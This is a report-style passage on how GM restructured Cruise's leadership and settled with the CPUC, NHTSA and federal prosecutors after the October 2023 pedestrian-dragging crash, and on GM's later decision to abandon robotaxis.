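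The layoff was only part of the problem. Quinn Emanuel had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and documents for the seven weeks between its hiring and the December cuts. Cruise could have passed on the existing notes of the October interviews sooner, or the lawyers could have asked early for everyone who had been on shift. Cruise could also have made cooperation with the inquiry a condition of severance pay, though nothing in its published terms suggests it did.

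The firm said the missing interviews were not "essential to the accuracy of its Report" given the other evidence. This is convincing for its main finding, because the documents already showed that many employees knew about the dragging before the first briefing, regardless of what the operators might have added.

It is less convincing about the night itself. Two interviewees remembered people discussing the dragging in the online crisis meeting, and one placed the discussion before 4 a.m. They may have been recalling the reaction to Wood's 3:45 a.m. message. The operators could have said whether they had told a supervisor before then. Cruise published its first press statement at 12:53 a.m., and Quinn Emanuel concluded that the people drafting it did not yet know about the dragging. If an operator had already reported the dragging, the information was available inside Cruise when the company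 gave the public its version of the crash.

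## The leaders GM put in and what they achieved

### GM takes charge

GM began taking over before Vogt left. On 14 November 2023, the day after a board meeting, Cruise announced that Craig Glidden, GM's executive vice president for legal and policy and a Cruise board member, would become its chief administrative officer. He would keep his GM job and oversee Cruise's legal, policy, communications and finance teams. Cruise presented this as extra support for Vogt, but it put Glidden between Vogt and the staff who dealt with regulators and reporters. Axios' *GM grabs the wheel at Cruise amid self-driving taxi doubts* (2023) called it a more hands-on role for GM. Vogt resigned five days after the announcement.

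Glidden had done similar work at GM. He joined as general counsel in 2015, and General Motors (2024) credits him with guiding the company through the end of the lawsuits and government oversight that followed its recall over deadly ignition switch defects. He also helped set up ways for employees to raise safety concerns.

When Vogt resigned, the board named two presidents instead of a new chief executive, according to the company statement published in *Kyle Vogt resigns from robotaxi company Cruise* (Wessling, 2023). Mo Elshenawy, who had been running engineering, became president and chief technology officer. Glidden became president and remained chief administrative officer. The chief executive position stayed vacant for nearly eight months.

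Elshenawy was responsible for the technology, and Glidden for most of the functions that had failed in October. Glidden represented Cruise in the government inquiries and signed the filing that sent the Quinn Emanuel report to the CPUC. By June 2024 he also ran human resources. Mathews found in GM's securities filings that Glidden's base salary rose from $850,000 to $1.1 million because of the extra work.

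After Elshenawy's promotion, one of the two people in charge came from the old management. Cruise needed someone who knew the system, and Quinn Emanuel's report gave GM no particular reason to remove him because the firm had not reviewed the cars' engineering. His promotion still shows that GM was mainly replacing the people who handled disclosure.

Jon McNeill, a GM director who had been president of Tesla and chief operating officer of the ride-hailing company Lyft, joined Cruise's board in early November and became vice chairman, under Barra, when Vogt left. Mike Abbott, GM's head of software and services, took an observer's seat, which normally lets someone attend meetings without voting. Mathews also reported that GM's chief communications officer and other senior GM leaders sometimes sat in. GM already controlled the board, so these changes gave it little extra formal power, but they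 brought more GM people into board meetings.

Cruise announced in January 2024 that experienced GM leaders had moved in below board level to support its legal, government affairs and communications teams. It did not name them or say how many there were.

### A safety chief with a veto

In early November 2023, while Vogt was still in charge, Cruise created the post of chief safety officer, who would report directly to the chief executive. Louise Zhang, the vice president of safety and systems, filled the role temporarily. The board also planned to hire an outside expert to assess Cruise's safety operations and culture, and to have Exponent review its safety systems and technology more broadly. Cruise does not seem to have published the results of either review.

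Steve Kenner started as permanent safety chief on 12 February 2024, according to Newsday (2024). He had begun his career as a GM engineer and later became Ford's global director of automotive safety. He had also worked at several self-driving companies and came to Cruise from Kodiak, which makes self-driving trucks. GM's president, Mark Reuss, interviewed him.

Cruise had no chief executive, so Kenner initially reported to Glidden and, according to Cruise, would also work directly with the board. This departed from the November plan, but it had the advantage that Kenner did not answer to Elshenawy, whose engineers had to get the cars back on the road.

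Kenner's main power was a veto over the relaunch. Mathews reported that Cruise reorganized its operations so that he could block any step, even putting manually driven cars on the street. One former employee told her that when Vogt was chief executive, his decisions about deploying cars were "basically being made on the fly at night."

The veto would have been useful during the fast expansion of 2023, but it might not have changed Vogt and West's decision on 3 October not to ground the fleet. Mathews describes a power to stop cars from going out, not to recall cars already in service. No public example shows Kenner using the veto, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ever changed a decision.

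Kenner also shared the work of repairing relations with officials. By May 2024 he was travelling between Phoenix, Houston, Dallas, Austin, San Francisco and Washington to meet them. GM's head of product safety, Regina Carto, had joined all his meetings with NHTSA, and she and Kenner spoke almost daily. Kenner told Mathews that the previous leaders had "exercised very poor judgment" in dealing with regulators.

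### How much of the law firm's advice Cruise took

Quinn Emanuel's recommendations take up the last six pages of the report Cruise filed with the CPUC. Cruise promised in January 2024 to "act on all" of them, but the public record confirms action on only some. In the table, "not confirmed" means there is no public evidence either way.

| Recommendation | What Cruise is known to have done |
|---|---|
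| Hire new senior leaders who are committed to openness | Adopted |
| Create a small regulatory team from several departments, reporting to the chief executive with board oversight | Not confirmed; Cruise had no chief executive until July 2024 |
| Replace the huge crisis group with a small team that stays in place until the crisis is over | Not confirmed |
| Have a safety chief or senior engineer, plus a regulatory lawyer, approve every crash report | Cruise hired a safety chief; the approval rule is not confirmed |
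| Correct crash reports promptly when new facts emerge | Partly adopted; Cruise amended four older reports |
| Train managers and staff in what regulators require | Not confirmed |
| Consider adding former senior government officials to the legal, government affairs and communications teams | Cruise brought in GM leaders; former officials not confirmed |
| Consider employing investigators or former police officers to gather facts after a crash | Not confirmed |

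Cruise clearly followed the advice about personnel, and it had started early, creating the safety post in November and dismissing the nine leaders in December. Quinn Emanuel was already advising the boards by then, so Cruise might not have made all these changes without the lawyers.

It is much harder to check whether Cruise followed the advice about procedures. A company has little reason to announce that it has set up a small crisis team, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that Cruise ignored this advice. But Cruise most needed to prove that its procedures had improved, because in October 2023 it had no agreed way of making sure that regulators heard about the dragging.

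The approval rule for crash reports was probably the most valuable of the procedural recommendations. A company lawyer had approved the first report to NHTSA, which left out the dragging, so a lawyer's signature alone would not have been enough. An engineer or safety chief who had to sign a description of what the car did would have been much more likely to notice the omission. The lawyers who made the recommendations also wanted Cruise to name the people who approved each report, so that senior leaders would have a stake in its accuracy.

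### Why GM chose Marc Whitten

On 25 June 2024, Cruise named Marc Whitten chief executive, effective 16 July (Cruise, 2024). Whitten had been a founding engineer of Microsoft's Xbox console and its online service, Xbox Live. He was then chief product officer at the speaker company Sonos, ran Fire TV, Kindle and other entertainment products at Amazon, and led product and technology for part of Unity, which makes software for building games and other 3D applications.

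None of these jobs was in carmaking or transport regulation. Cruise explained the choice by saying that Whitten had led large teams through changes in technology and knew software, hardware, platforms and services. This makes some sense for a robotaxi company, which has to combine a complicated machine with an app and a service people want to use. GM had also already assigned Glidden to handle regulators and Kenner to handle safety. GM seems to have chosen a product executive because it was preparing for Cruise to grow again.

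Elshenawy, Glidden and Kenner all reported to Whitten, which gave Kenner the reporting line that Cruise had promised in November. Glidden gave up GM's top legal job to concentrate on Cruise, though he remained a strategic adviser at GM. Grant Dixton, formerly of Boeing and the games company Activision Blizzard, replaced him. Nick Mulholland, who had led communications at the electric carmaker Rivian, became Cruise's head of communications and marketing.

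When GM appointed Whitten, Cruise had no driverless cars on the road anywhere, and its main rival, Waymo, was far ahead. That same day Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its San Francisco robotaxi service to everyone, Liedtke (2024) reported in *GM brings in Xbox engineer as CEO to steer beleaguered Cruise robotaxi*. Waymo's waiting list had reached 300,000 people.

### Back on the road, with drivers

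Cruise announced in May 2024 that it would resume testing its self-driving system on public roads in Phoenix, with people at the wheel ready to take over. By late June it was also doing this in Houston and Dallas, and testing in Dubai. Kenner planned to map each city again, offer rides with a human supervisor in the car, and only then remove the supervisor.

This was slower than anything Cruise had done under Vogt but wider than the single-city relaunch Elshenawy had described in December. Some former employees who had worried about the old pace welcomed the change. Cruise was still well short of where it had been before the crash, and it never restarted a driverless service.

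The new leaders' bigger failure was in California. At the beginning of April 2024 Cruise sent the DMV its responses to try to get its driverless permits back, and in mid-May the department told Mathews that it was still reviewing them. There is no sign that the DMV restored either permit before GM gave up on robotaxis. Cruise had kept its permission to test with a human driver throughout, so the new leaders regained no formal permission in the state where the company had built its business.

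San Francisco had asked the California Public Utilities Commission to reconsider its August 2023 decision to let Cruise expand its paid service, along with a similar decision for Waymo. The commission rejected the Waymo request in November 2023, but the Cruise request was still pending in June 2024, according to the commission's *Monthly Activity Report* (2024).

### Settling with the regulators

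The new leaders did better at closing the cases left over from the crash. In December 2023 the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for withholding information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and report more data about collisions. An administrative law judge refused Cruise's request for mediation and told the company to attend a hearing in February and bring a witness who knew the Quinn Emanuel report first-hand.

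Cruise then raised its offer to $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum the commission could impose, $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise had withheld information. The commission issued its decision accepting the deal on 20 June 2024. Cruise also agreed to send reports on collisions in California to the commission and NHTSA.

The commission relied on Quinn Emanuel's findings instead of carrying out the independent investigation that San Francisco's transport agency had asked for, as SFist (2024) noted. That was a questionable shortcut, because the law firm had not interviewed the commission's own analyst, whose account of the October telephone call contradicted Cruise's. Another investigation would have been valuable for finding out what happened, though it could not have added much to the fine, which was already at its maximum.

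NHTSA's settlement was more demanding. The agency signed it on 26 September 2024 and announced it four days later, when Chapman (2024), in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, reported the $1.5 million penalty. The penalty covered the two incomplete crash reports. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise also had to:

- submit a plan within 60 days for improving its crash reporting, including procedures and training;
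- report every 90 days on where and how its cars were driving, software changes, traffic violations and the safety targets it used to decide whether to expand or cut back;
- meet the agency every 90 days, with GM representatives present.

The order was to last two years, and NHTSA could extend it for another year. It did not end the agency's separate investigation into how the cars drove. Cruise had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all for low-speed crashes without severe injuries. This is some of the best evidence that its reporting had improved, although Cruise did the review itself.

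The improvement plan addressed some of the same issues as Quinn Emanuel's advice eight months earlier. The plan could include changes Cruise had already made, so the requirement does not prove that Cruise had done nothing, but NHTSA evidently wanted more than the company's assurance.

Federal prosecutors settled their case in November with the deferred prosecution agreement and its $500,000 fine. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which hardly mattered to a company that had lost that much roughly every seven hours in 2023. The reporting duties might have mattered, because they would have let NHTSA monitor Cruise's expansion and question the safety targets behind each step. But the improvement plan wasn't due until late November, and GM decided to leave the business before most of the regular reports came due in late December.

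### GM gives up on robotaxis

On 10 December 2024, less than five months after Whitten started, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) attributes the decision to the time and money needed to expand the business and to an increasingly competitive market. Barra told analysts that launching, maintaining and growing a robotaxi business took "quite a bit of capital," according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024).

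GM planned to combine Cruise's technical staff with its own to work on driver assistance and, eventually, self-driving cars for private owners. It already owned about 90 percent of Cruise and had agreements to raise its share above 97 percent. GM planned to finish the restructuring in the first half of 2025 and expected it to save more than $1 billion a year after that.

GM did not mention the crash among its reasons. Cost was a problem, and a national robotaxi service would have needed far more money. But the crash also made it harder to compete, because Cruise had spent more than a year without driverless cars on the road while Waymo kept expanding. "When you're standing still, and Waymo's moving forward—it's a big difference," the Morningstar analyst David Whiston had told Mathews in May. Kenner's cautious relaunch may have been the right way to regain trust, but it also meant GM would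 have to pay for longer before Cruise could earn much.

In February 2025 GM completed the takeover and cut about half of Cruise's remaining staff. Whitten left after about seven months as chief executive. Kenner also left, and by April he was chief safety officer of the self-driving truck company Torc (Torc, 2025). By 2026, the remaining Cruise staff and technology were part of GM's work on personal vehicles, including Super Cruise, its hands-free driving system.
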